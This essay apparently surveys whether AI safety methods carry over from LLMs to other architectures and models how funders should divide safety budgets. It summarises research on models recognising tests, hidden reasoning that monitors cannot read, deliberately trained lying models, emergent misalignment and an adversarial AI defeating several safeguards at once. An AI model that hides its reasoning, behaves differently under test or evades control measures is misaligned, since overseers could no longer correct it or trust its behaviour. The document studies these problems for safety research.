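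One case can't show how often this happens, and lithography is famous because it lasted so long. Henderson also mentions iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, which all improved dramatically once a rival threatened them but were still replaced. A late burst of improvement in LLMs would be a reason to expect a delay in their replacement, but not to stop preparing for a successor.

### Bets on the transformer

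Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine-learning researchers, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarks for language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. In Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *Is attention all you need?*, traders put his chances at 64% at one point in 2026.

Forecasters on Metaculus have been much more confident than traders on Manifold. For *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which asked about December 2025, 66 forecasters put the probability at 94% shortly before the question closed. On another Metaculus question, with the same date as the bet, the forecast rose from an early 90% to 98%. The difference may come partly from Manifold's use of play money, since a trader who ties it up for months to correct a price gains very little.

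Frankle will very probably win. Even hybrids such as Kimi K3 keep some full attention, so it would be odd to say they aren't transformer-like. The judges might hesitate, though, over a model that uses linear attention in most of its layers.

Confidence that the transformer will remain the leading design is lower over longer periods. In *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, traders at one point gave only a 44% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly everything) would be a transformer, even though the rules count linear-attention models as transformers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also informally bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would be as big an advance as the transformer was. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 16%. Lindy's law gives about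 11% for the same deadline, counting from December 2026, but the rough agreement means little because the market had only five traders.

All of these bets are about architecture. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that trader is right, Frankle will win his bet, but safety researchers will still face systems that behave quite differently from those they studied before.

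### Whether a new design or advanced AI comes first

How much a shift matters depends on how long there is for it to happen. Take the nine-year median from Lindy's law, and suppose that the yearly chance of a shift is constant, that the yearly chance of advanced AI is too, and that neither event affects the other. The rate of each event is then inversely proportional to its median, and the chance that the shift comes first is its share of the combined rate. If advanced AI has a median of four years, that chance is

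(1/9) / (1/9 + 1/4) = 4/13 ≈ 31%.

With a median of fourteen years, the probability is 14/23 ≈ 61%. Assuming a constant risk makes little difference here, because Lindy's declining risk for the shift gives 32% and 56%.

Two forecasts from November 2026 roughly match these cases. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

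Neither forecast fits perfectly. Patel thinks such AI could plausibly arrive as early as 2027, so a median for that forecast might be well under four years. With a median of two years, the chance that a shift comes first falls to 18%. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while a constant risk with a fourteen-year median gives only about 10% by then. Full automation is also a later milestone than the first AI able to cause a catastrophe, so 61% is probably too high even for someone who shares Erdil's views.

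The choice of starting date for Lindy's law matters about as much as the choice of forecaster:

| Median wait for a shift | Shift comes first if advanced AI has a 4-year median | Shift comes first if advanced AI has a 14-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (clock starts in 2022) | 50% | 78% |
| 9 years (clock starts in 2017) | 31% | 61% |
| 16 years (clock starts in 2010) | 20% | 47% |

The two events probably affect each other. The calculation assumes that LLMs could become advanced AI without a shift, which LeCun and Byrnes both doubt. If they are right, a shift has to come before advanced AI. Giving them a 20% chance of being right raises the 31% to about 45% and the 61% to about 69%.

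A new design that appeared before LLMs became dangerous might still not displace them. Even with the data centres already built, it would need time to catch up while LLMs kept improving. If that took two years, the design would have to appear at least two years before LLMs became dangerous. The chance of that is about 22% with the four-year median and 55% with the fourteen-year one.

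## Which safety methods carry over to other architectures

How far a shift away from LLMs would set safety research back depends on how much of today's work would still apply. Researchers could reuse their methods on a new system, but they would have to check whether their findings about LLMs also held for it. Suppose a team gives an LLM programming tasks that it can pass by cheating, and finds that a model rewarded for cheating goes on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Another team could probably use the same tasks on a different architecture, even if the result was different.

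Much alignment research could carry over to other architectures because many of its questions apply to any system that learns, such as whether auditors can find a goal that another team has secretly trained into a model. Once someone has framed a question well, repeating the experiment on another system is mostly programming, and AI agents can now do much of that. This assumes that developers can train the new system to do specific things and that it isn't vastly more capable than people.

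Even people who expect many safety methods to carry over worry that a new system might generalise from its training differently. A test that reliably identifies LLMs that flatter users could produce a score for another kind of system, but the score might not predict how that system behaves outside the test. A funder therefore needs to know both whether a method would run on another design and whether its results would mean the same thing there. Most experiments so far have tested only whether the method runs.

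### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test needs only a system that can take part in a staged situation, so a hybrid, a diffusion model or Mamba could take most of today's tests unchanged. But nearly all of these tests consist of text, and a JEPA that controls a warehouse robot couldn't hold a conversation. Testers could still leave it alone with a chance to cheat, but they would have to rebuild each situation in a simulated warehouse.

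*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in different ways, all based on a Llama model with about a billion weights. One answered at once, one wrote out its steps, and two, called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden states. Each model answered the same questions with and without a hint, a remark in which the user suggests an answer. The hint was always correct, so a model that followed it would score higher.

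| Model | Maths, no hint | Maths, hint | Common sense, no hint | Common sense, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.5% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Writes its reasoning | 61.9% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 86.4% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

The common-sense questions alone understate how much hints affect models that reason in hidden states. Both hidden-state models rarely followed the hint on those questions, but on maths it cut their accuracy nearly in half, even though it didn't get them to give the suggested answer. After some further training on questions with hints, both gave the suggested answer more than 93% of the time, so rarely following hints in the original test didn't show that they would keep resisting them.

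Tests of LLMs can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* says the company later made the situations in Petri, its automated tool for behavioural tests, more realistic and added 70 new ones. Those improvements address the clues that LLMs use to recognise tests, but a different kind of system might notice other clues or none.

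### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can practise finding and correcting the fault. This requires a system they can train to do a specific thing, which includes almost any neural network. The method has already worked on a rival architecture.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took Mamba and a transformer of similar size, both pretrained on the same text, and trained them to answer truthfully when a question contained the name "Alice" and falsely when it contained "Bob". They then built probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity which answer is true. They trained the probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions.

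On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one type of probe averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer over eleven sets of questions. Another type averaged 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer. Both models therefore held information about the right answer while giving the wrong one, and the same types of probe could find it in both. A related method, which looks for unusual activity without using labels for what is true, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

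Ferreira and colleagues similarly trained models that reason in hidden states to follow hints. But a fault trained in deliberately may not resemble one that arises by itself, and the difference could be larger in a new design. An agent that learned only from reward might develop faults by finding clever ways to earn it. Practising on a fault as crude as lying to Bob might not help much in finding such faults.

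### Honesty training

Honesty training needs a system that makes statements and a way to check and reward them. Hybrids and text diffusion models meet these conditions. A robot controlled by a world model may make no statements, which would leave nothing to reward. An agent trained on reward alone might learn to speak, but it wouldn't have read millions of examples of people being honest and dishonest. If honesty training works on LLMs partly because they have already learned the concept of honesty from human text, the same training might teach such an agent only to say whatever the graders like.

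*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether safety methods transfer between models of different sizes, but not between architectures. Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, and each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test that the AI hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI agents could find such methods this quickly for a new architecture, it would matter less whether existing ones carry over.

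Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging account from Anthropic, where alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both reports can be right, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure and checked the results in situations fairly close to those tests. A character is supposed to guide a model everywhere, including in situations that nobody thought to cover in its training.

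Lindsey's report is bad news for LLM safety, but it is weaker evidence about transfer to other architectures than it might seem. Suppose a kind of honesty training works in 50% of the situations that matter for an LLM and in 40% for its successor. The transfer rate is then 40/50 = 0.8, which is high, although neither system is honest enough to trust. The report does undermine any confidence that the successor would reach 40%, because training often fails to carry over from one situation to another within the same model, which is a smaller step than moving to a new architecture. Developers would therefore have to test a familiar training method on a new architecture almost as thoroughly as a new method.

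### Interpretability

Many interpretability tools need little more than access to a system's internal activity. In a transformer, each layer reads a running list of numbers for each word, adds to those numbers and passes them on. Mamba and the diffusion models that researchers have studied also work this way, so a tool that reads or changes the list can work on a model without attention.

Researchers can steer a model by taking its average activity on examples of a behaviour, subtracting its average activity on examples of the opposite, and adding the difference back in while the model is working. Paulo and colleagues tried this with seven behaviours. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer, and it had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. In RWKV, which like Mamba has a fixed-size memory, several effects were smaller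 than in a transformer but more consistent from layer to layer. The researchers could also steer by changing the fixed-size memory itself, which a transformer doesn't have, but combining the two methods added only a little.

The tuned lens estimates what word a model would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these estimates improved steadily from layer to layer.

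A more ambitious tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate copies and for the total strength of the features it uses. Suppose that part of the activity is (3, 4). The autoencoder could build it from two features or from one:

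- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 7
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 5.

Both copies are exact, so training favours the single feature. This calculation doesn't involve attention. More generally, there is reason to expect sparse features in other designs, because a system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task.

Sparse autoencoders needed some redesign before they worked on diffusion models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained them on two such models, Dream and LLaDA. Many positions are still blank while a diffusion model generates text, so they trained separate autoencoders for blank and filled positions. They also steered the model in each of its 30 rounds of generation.

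Steering often worked better than in comparable LLMs. It was scored on how much it brought out the intended concept, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen, the LLM it was compared with. In one of the middle layers, however, Qwen scored higher, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11.

Findings about particular parts of a network are harder to carry over to other architectures. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. This training had made all three misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads, separate units within the attention mechanism,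 that were most involved in the misbehavior, and three of the top five were in the same positions in all three versions.

When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each version's top five attention heads with the original model's, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. A developer could use the list of these heads to monitor other versions of the same model. The list would be useless for Mamba, which has no attention heads, but the procedure for finding important parts might still help.

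*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) searches four families of transformer (Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma) for a direction in each model's activity that goes with misalignment. In the first three families, steering along this direction changed 21 to 51 of 115 answers, while random directions of the same size changed at most two. The result for Gemma was borderline. Directions from Gemma and Qwen also reduced misalignment in other families, but Llama's had little effect outside Llama. Transfer can therefore be uneven even among transformers.

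Interpretability may be becoming more portable as researchers change what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems, and Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. Neither team did so to prepare for new architectures, but a probe for deception would depend on fewer details of the transformer than a complete map of how the transformer works.

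Some of the newest practical tools depend on language instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool in which one part describes a model's internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

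Both parts of the tool start out as copies of the model under study, so that model has to be able to write. A hybrid should be able to, but a copy of a JEPA couldn't describe anything. Researchers might instead convert a JEPA's activity into the corresponding activity of an LLM and translate that into words. This would work only if the two systems had similar concepts.

### Whether different systems learn the same concepts

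Some researchers expect capable models to come to represent the world in similar ways, because they all learn from the same world. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could reuse much of what they know about an LLM's internals by matching its concepts with those of a new system.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared features in two small models trained on the same text, a transformer called Pythia with 160 million weights and a version of Mamba with 130 million. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to get 24,576 features from each layer and ran both models on a million tokens. They then matched each transformer feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

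Two further comparisons show how good that is. Features from a second Pythia model, trained from a different random start, matched the first with an average of 0.76. When the researchers kept the same Pythia model and only retrained the autoencoders, the average was 0.81. The gap between 0.74 and a perfect match is 0.26, and it divides roughly into

- 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 from the autoencoders
- 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05 from training the model again
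- 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02 from changing the architecture.

The two models matched only when the researchers compared features, and comparing individual neurons showed almost no similarity. They also found that Mamba continues repeated phrases using a mechanism much like the one in transformers, but often stores information about a word at the next word's position. A tool that looked only at the word's own position could miss that information.

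The evidence is weaker for the concepts that matter most to safety. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for punctuation or word endings. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these pairs shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples, which could be a problem for a monitor meant to detect whether a particular sentence is deceptive.

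Pythia and Mamba had also learned the same task, predicting the next word. A different task may lead a system to represent different parts of the world. The higher levels of H-JEPA, for instance, lost track of an object that moved unpredictably. An agent that learned only from reward might likewise have no detailed concept of human wishes, unless knowing about them earned it more reward.

Two systems whose concepts matched completely could still behave differently. For example, both could represent deception in the same way while only one avoided it. The hypothesis therefore supports reusing interpretability tools more than it supports trusting old behavioural tests.

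### Reading a model's written reasoning

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model reasons in words and writes down most of what matters. LLMs are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method could lose much of its value before any new architecture arrives.

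When a model reasons in hidden states, a monitor can't read the reasoning unless somebody can decode those states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried this on small models trained with the Coconut and CODI methods. They first checked whether the models needed their hidden reasoning. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without it, so decoding it would explain little, but the hidden reasoning did make a difference on maths problems.

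One problem asked how long a person spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked up which words or numbers each hidden state resembled most and found 30, 40 and 70 in that order. They recovered all the expected steps for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. They also changed the problems and checked whether the decoded steps changed to match, which helps rule out coincidence.

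Decoding worked less well when the model was wrong, but a safety monitor needs to work when something has gone wrong. Both methods train a model to imitate written steps, which may be why the model had such steps to decode. A model that developed its own way of thinking during reinforcement learning might not follow steps that a person would expect.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about what hidden states contain. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes them as structured enough to steer, and reports that steering them improved reasoning in models with up to 8 billion weights. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns earlier work had attributed to hidden-state reasoning also appear in comparable models without it, and even in untrained ones. Researchers who find a readable pattern therefore also have to show that changing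 it changes the answer.

Developers could design hidden reasoning to be easier to decode. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) presents a model that reasons in a fixed set of codes, and a decoder that turns them back into text. The decoder usually got the logic right but sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls these errors trivial, which is true in a maths exercise, but a wrong name could hide a theft if the decoder were used to monitor an AI agent that makes payments.

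Ferreira and colleagues tested whether monitors could work without readable reasoning. Each monitor had to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer, without seeing the answer the model would have given without the hint. Some monitors were LLMs that read whatever text was available, and another was a probe of the model's activity as it answered. The probe was the most consistent across maths and common-sense questions and all kinds of reasoning. LLMs that read written reasoning could match it on maths, where the steps sometimes led to a different answer from the one the model gave. Common-sense questions were harder, partly because many lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

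The type of question and the access to internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or hidden. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and the probe was trained on many labelled examples of the exact fault it was meant to detect. Developers of a new system won't always know which fault to expect. They can find unexpected faults by reading a model's reasoning, and a probe for a known fault can't replace that.

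### Theory that assumes no architecture

Results from agent foundations and similar theory carry over to any architecture that meets their assumptions. A theorem about agents that maximise reward applies to every such agent, whether it contains a transformer, a JEPA or neither, but not to a system that doesn't consistently pursue anything. Because the theory assumes so little about the system, it gives developers little guidance on what to change in a particular one. Nobody can measure how well it transfers by rerunning an experiment, so the case that it does rests on argument.

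Some theory depends on the training method but not on a particular architecture. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and tests it on several training set-ups. The account might be even more useful for the reward-only agents that David Silver's company wants to build.

Much AI control research, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned AI, requires only that the AI run as a computer program. Developers can record what it does, limit its access and require approval for risky actions. These methods should carry over to almost any route to advanced AI, but perhaps not to much more capable systems. The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that they will probably fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Several methods could fail at about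 the same point, in LLMs and other architectures alike. Funding many kinds of monitoring may therefore provide less protection than the variety suggests.

The table ranks the methods from least to most dependent on a particular architecture.

| Method | What it needs | Measured transfer | Transfer supported only by argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of goal-directed systems | A system that fits its assumptions | None | Any route with goal-directed systems |
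| AI control | A program whose actions people can record and limit | None between architectures | Almost any route, up to some level of ability |
| Behavioural tests | Situations the system can take part in | The same hint test ran on written and hidden reasoning, with very different results | Other routes, with new material for systems that don't use language |
| Models trained to misbehave | A system that researchers can train to do specific things | Mamba and small hidden-state models | Most systems that learn |
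| Honesty training | Statements that somebody can check and reward | Larger models only, up to 4.7 times the size | Other systems that make statements |
| Probes and steering | Access to internal activity, and examples of the behaviour | Mamba, RWKV and hidden-state models, with mixed strength | World models and agents trained on reward alone |
| Sparse features | Access to internal activity, and a suitable place to read it | Mamba, and diffusion models after some redesign | Other large neural networks |
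| Translating activity into text | A model that can write, or concepts that match an LLM's | None between architectures | Hybrids directly, and world models if the concepts match |
| Findings about particular attention heads | The same heads in the same places | Three versions of one Qwen model | Close relatives of the same model |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words that leaves out little | Partial decoding of small models trained to imitate written steps | Hidden reasoning that developers design to be readable |

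## Dividing a budget among several routes

A funder who knew how much LLM safety work would carry over to other routes would still have to decide how much money those routes should get. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the answer depends on.

Suppose LLMs have a 70% chance of producing the first dangerous system, route B has 20% and route C has 10%. A funder has 100 units of money and wants to maximise

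0.7 × benefit of LLM work + 0.2 × benefit of B work + 0.1 × benefit of C work,

where each benefit is what the safety work would achieve if its route won. For now, assume that work on one route is useless on the others.

If benefits grew in proportion to spending, all 100 units should go to LLMs, because each unit would do 3.5 times as much good on LLMs as on B. Diminishing returns are the reason to split the money.

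### How quickly returns diminish

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the money spent on a route adds the same benefit. The value of one more unit is the route's chance divided by the money it already has. The best split is 70/20/10, which makes that value 0.01 on every route. Under square-root returns, doubling the benefit takes four times the money. The best shares are proportional to the squares of the chances (0.49, 0.04 and 0.01), or about 91/7/2.

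Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues for the first pattern in fields with many unrelated problems, citing evidence such as data on drug approvals and the history of research. To see why it might arise, suppose that a field has ten problems that cost about 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost about 10 and ten that cost about 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost 10 units, the next ten cost 100 and the last ten cost 1,000. Cotton-Barratt assumes that hard problems are worth no more than easy ones on average, and warns that the pattern can break down at the beginning or end of a field. Neglected routes are at the beginning, where a strictly logarithmic curve can't be right because it would make the first dollar spent on an untouched route infinitely valuable.

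Measurements of individual researchers fall between the two curves. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that at one leading American institution, 1% more funding for a lead researcher was associated with about 0.33% more papers but about 0.11% lower quality. If safety benefits grew like the number of papers, the best split would be about 83/13/5, and if they grew like the number of papers times their quality, it would be about 78/16/6. Mongeon (2016) also found diminishing returns among 12,720 researchers in Québec. But giving one scientist more money is different from adding scientists to a field, so these figures are only a rough guide.

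A funder who can't tell which curve is right could choose 80/14/6. Under either curve, this split does as well as the best split would with 97% of the money. Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses it to study who should pay for the computing power that safety research needs, and when. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also speeds up capability research.

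### When a small share is too small

Under square-root returns, route C gets only 1.9 units, which may not be enough to fund a working team. If a route needed at least 5 units to achieve anything, the funder would do better to raise C's share to 5 than to drop it. Dropping C would be better if the minimum were above about 7 units.

The closest precedent for this model is *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990). Kitcher imagines chemists choosing between two ways of finding a molecule's structure. They all use the method they agree is more promising, and the problem remains unsolved. As a group, they would have had a better chance if some had tried the other method, even though each of them thought it less promising. Kitcher also mentions the few geologists who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out. A funder can likewise believe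 that LLMs will reach advanced AI first and still fund safety research on another route.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of people, then improves quickly and finally levels off. If there are too few people to get the full benefit of even one method, they should all work on the better one. A larger workforce should be split between methods. A small foundation might therefore be right to choose a single route, although the field as a whole should cover several. The foundation should also count other funders' money towards the minimum a route needs, because a route that needs 5 units of funding and already has 4 is only one short.

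Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help a method reach its critical mass by switching their whole group to it. One grant to an established group could therefore achieve more than the same money spread over several isolated researchers.

### Counting the work that others fund

A funder rarely starts from nothing. Suppose that other people already spend 96 units on LLMs, 3 on B and 1 on C, which is about as lopsided as Byrnes's guess about the field. Under logarithmic returns, one more unit is worth

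- 0.7 / 96 = 0.007 on LLMs
- 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 on B
- 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 on C.

The least likely route is the best place for the next unit because it has had so little work. The next ten units should go to the neglected routes, about 6.3 to B and 3.7 to C. LLMs would get nothing more until the funder had spent about 37 units on the other two. The 70/20/10 split is therefore a target for the whole field. A funder who applied it to their own small budget would leave the field nearly as lopsided as before.

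This kind of neglect is common where researchers compete. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that a competitive market puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns, so good problems get solved too soon.

Researchers also find it hard to see what others are working on. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one. With full information, most worked on the hard project, which needed more people. When each scientist could see only nearby colleagues, most chose the easy one, and when they could see very few, nobody worked on the hard one. Safety funders have a similar problem, because the available counts of safety research sort it by method or topic, not by the kind of AI it would help with. An inexpensive survey of who works on which route would show whether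 96/3/1 is close to the actual split.

### How transfer changes the answer

So far, LLM work has been useless if another route wins. Suppose instead that each unit spent on LLMs also counts as a fraction of a unit on B and on C. A new LLM grant then does some good on all three routes. The 96 units of existing work also make B and C less neglected. At a transfer rate of 10%, they add 9.6 units to each, so B has 12.6 and C has 10.6. One more unit on B is worth 0.2 / 12.6 = 0.0159, and one more on LLMs is worth

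0.7 / 96 + 0.1 × (0.2 / 12.6 + 0.1 / 10.6) = 0.0098.

The table gives the value of one more unit at other transfer rates, in thousandths.

| Transfer rate | LLMs | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 25.6 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| 18% | 10.1 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Once the transfer rate passes about 18%, the next unit of budget should go to LLM work. The value of LLM work rises only slightly down the table, while that of work on C falls by a factor of about 50. Transfer matters mainly because it shows how much of the work on neglected routes has already been done.

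This makes the transfer rate the most valuable of these numbers to measure. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether the rate is 5% or 30%, or whether B's chance is 10% or 30% (with LLMs' chance changing to offset the difference). For either value of B's chance, the next unit belongs on a neglected route if the rate is 5% and on LLMs if it is 30%, so only learning the rate could change the decision. If both rates seemed equally likely and B's chance was 20%, learning the rate would make the next unit worth about 12% more on average. The rate is also easier to study than B's chance, since researchers can already run today's safety methods on Mamba or a hybrid.

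The transfer rate differs between routes and between projects. The evidence on other architectures suggests that much LLM safety work would probably carry over to a hybrid, so hybrids may need little money of their own. Brain-like AI has a stronger claim to its own funding because less would carry over to it. Within LLM research, a funder can also favour the projects that carry over best. If the existing LLM work transfers at 5%, a new LLM project that transfers at more than about 43% is still worth more than a project on B. A general method for detecting deception might exceed that rate, while a study of particular attention heads would not.

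### Danger, usefulness and the chance of a stall

If some routes would be more dangerous than others, each route's weight should be its chance of winning, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it wins and by the share of that danger which research could remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% for LLMs and 30% for B and C, and that research could remove the same share on every route. The weights become 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03, and the logarithmic split changes from 70/20/10 to about 44/38/19. If research could remove only a third as large a share of the danger from C, because nobody has a system to test, C's weight falls to 0.01 and the split becomes 50/43/7.

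A route that is both likely and dangerous can therefore deserve little money if nobody knows how to make it safer. A route that would be fairly safe anyway can also deserve little. People who call a route "important" may mean that it is likely, dangerous or open to useful research, so a funder should ask which they mean.

AI progress might also stall before any route becomes dangerous, in which case Shah and colleagues expect their safety plan to "fail relatively gracefully". Giving a stall a 30% chance would cut the chances of the three routes to 49%, 14% and 7%. This makes safety research less valuable overall, but the best split stays the same because the routes' chances keep the same proportions. The possibility that LLM progress stalls and another route later becomes dangerous is already included in the other route's chance.

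### Safety methods that fail together

Several safety methods protect a system better than one only if they don't always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of a system with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures always coincide, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single method.

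Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- Developers aren't willing or able to pay the cost of the method.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training makes a model misbehave in general (emergent misalignment).
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
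- What a model learns from alignment training generalises dangerously to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
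| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal activity behind a behaviour | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so adding those two methods to human feedback protects against none of them. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalisation. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have few weaknesses in theory, but they are so expensive or reduce performance so much that companies may not use them.

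Dung and Mai base these ratings on argument rather than experiments, and call them exploratory. Some are debatable even by their own reasoning. For instance, they rate iterated amplification in their table as not prone to early deception or collusion, but write in the text that AIs working on its separate subtasks may be prone to both. Counting conditions also doesn't account for how likely each one is. The overlap among the three cheapest methods is the firmest result, because they all train the same kind of model with similar feedback.

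Most of the seven conditions could arise on more than one route. People who can't judge an LLM's research may be equally unable to judge the actions of an agent that learned only from reward. Projects on the two routes would then fail for the same reason. In the model, this overlap doesn't change the total directly, because only one route wins. But if a project fails on LLMs, a funder should expect less from similar work on other routes. The methods made for the winning route will also have to work alongside those carried over from LLMs.

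Suppose that route B wins, and that developers have one method from LLM research and another made for B, each with a 30% chance of working. At least one works 51% of the time if they are independent. A formula from Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, shows that a correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 40.5%. An independent method with only a 15% chance of working would have been just as good a partner:

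1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 40.5%.

Dasgupta and Maskin also show that competing research teams tend to choose projects that are too similar. When one team tries something unusual, the other team is more likely to succeed if the first fails. Society benefits from this, but the team that tried the unusual project isn't rewarded for it.

A project is an independent bet if the facts that would make the existing projects fail would not make it fail too. To check this, a funder can ask each applicant what would have to be true for the project to fail, then see how many other grants would fail for the same reason. Funding human feedback research on both LLMs and hybrids covers two architectures, but the two projects would fail for nearly the same reasons. Human feedback and representation engineering are more independent of each other, even when applied to the same LLM. Krakovna applied a similar standard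 in 2017, counting research as worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. One neglected assumption was that advanced AI would consist of separately trained parts, some of which could check the others.

This reasoning may fail if an AI actively tries to get around its safeguards. The forum post *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack* makes this objection to Dung and Mai's approach, arguing that an intelligent adversary can cause normally unrelated failures to happen together. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) accepts that a very powerful AI might break every defence at once, but argues that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced.

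The objection matters even if it is rarely right. If there is a 1% chance that an AI can defeat all ten methods together, the risk in Dung and Mai's example rises from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. An eleventh method of the same kind would then barely reduce the risk. Making such an AI less likely, or keeping some of the defences secret from it, would help more.

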